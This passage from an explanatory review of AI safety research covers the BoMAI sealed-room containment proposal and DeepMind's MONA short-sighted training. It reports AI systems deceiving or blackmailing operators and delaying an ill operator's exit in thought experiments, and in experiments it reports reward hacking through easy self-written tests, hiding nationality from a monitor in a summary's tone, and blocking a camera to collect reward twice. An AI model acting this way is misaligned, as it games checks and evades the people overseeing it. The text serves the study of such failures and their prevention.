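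Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of deception doesn't threaten humanity's survival, so people can learn from their mistakes. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can enter the room, hear a new proposal, and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. This should help, but the agent also chooses its criticism to convince, so the team may need another episode to criticise the criticism. The method works only if operators learn to spot bad arguments faster than they encounter new ones. Operators also keep any false beliefs when they leave the room. The agent has no reason to try to cause a disaster outside, but people could still cause one by building a flawed design that they had learned to trust.

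Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it the maximum reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. But the agent can affect that world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This is a good defence if the operator recognises the threat, but not if they carry out the agent's plan without knowing it.

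The door rule also gives the agent a reason to keep people in the room. If an operator with chest pains asks whether to see a doctor, an honest "yes" may end the episode and deprive the agent of its remaining reward.

The answers are also of limited use because the operator has to judge them before leaving the room. A cancer researcher could ask for a promising treatment, but a clinical trial takes years. If the trial's result determined the reward, the agent would have an incentive to influence the trial, and the room would no longer provide protection. The people running the system could make episodes longer, put several experts in the room, or install a machine that checks answers. BoMAI therefore suits problems whose solutions people or machines can check on the spot. For other problems, it gives whatever answer sounds best to the operator.

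The safety theorem also doesn't specify how many episodes will pass before the agent settles on benign world-models. Cohen and colleagues expect this potentially dangerous period to be harmless in practice. The agent should learn very early that an open door means no more reward, since the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. It should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, since it never observes that world directly. They admit that this argument is hand-waving, and it fits today's systems badly because a language model learns a great deal about the outside world from its training text, long before anyone could put it in a sealed room and teach it what opening the door does.

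### Building the room

The guarantee also needs a room that information can't leave. Cohen and colleagues propose a much more elaborate one than the Faraday cage and bunker of the 2012 paper. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside, though Cohen and colleagues consider the job much safer than coal mining.

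Vibration is the hardest leak to stop, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. One part of the support would damp vibrations and another would add random noise to mask the rest. More exotic leaks are possible in theory, such as through neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. A human body stops them slightly more often than air does, so a good enough detector outside could reveal where the operator was standing, though a typical person stops only one every few years.

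The design aims to keep leaks below a chosen number of bits per episode, relying on assumptions about how information can travel. A small leak alone would not give the agent a reason to influence the outside world. Somebody outside would have to pick up the signal, act on it, and change what happened in the room before the episode ended. A short time limit makes that harder, although anyone powerful enough to break through the walls could still do it. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford the room, but a company with millions of customers could not put each of them in one.

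### Short-sighted training without a room

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply short-sightedness to the training of ordinary AI systems. The method, from Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards count too, so a system can learn a plan whose early steps prepare a trick that pays off at the end. MONA counts only the reward for the current step:

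$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

*r^I* is the immediate reward, and *r^A* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. MONA deliberately uses short-sightedness, the flaw in high discount rates. The agent acts as if pursuing a long-term goal because the overseer rewards it for doing so, but it has no reason to learn a plan whose steps make no sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at step *i*, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and the two current rewards, but no later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training also has an incentive to control every later state and reward.

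The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so its code scored well on them but badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on the tests it wrote but better on the researchers' tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and treated identical figures from an English applicant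 as a cause for concern. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

The third setting was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two and collect the reward twice. The agent learned to do this when it was trained to maximize reward over many steps, but not when it was trained with MONA.

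BoMAI can plan over a whole episode because the sealed room protects its reward. MONA has no sealed room, so it must limit the agent's horizon to a step too small to do unacceptable damage. An oracle's answer is a single step, and one answer might be enough to persuade somebody to release it. MONA would not help against this, because the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval. MONA also limits only what training encourages. BoMAI maximises the reward for one episode by definition, but a neural network trained with MONA might pick up longer-term aims in some other way, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

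The overseer must also base the approval on a prediction, without seeing what the action led to. Consequence-invariant training has a similar requirement. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

This requirement makes the system less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could still mostly detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't follow.

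Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with approval from an imperfect source. In DeepMind's released data, the agent under ordinary training used the camera trick in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent, which received perfect approval, never used it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced that approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

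The agent did not learn to block the camera, but this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the results come from single runs. With much longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera.
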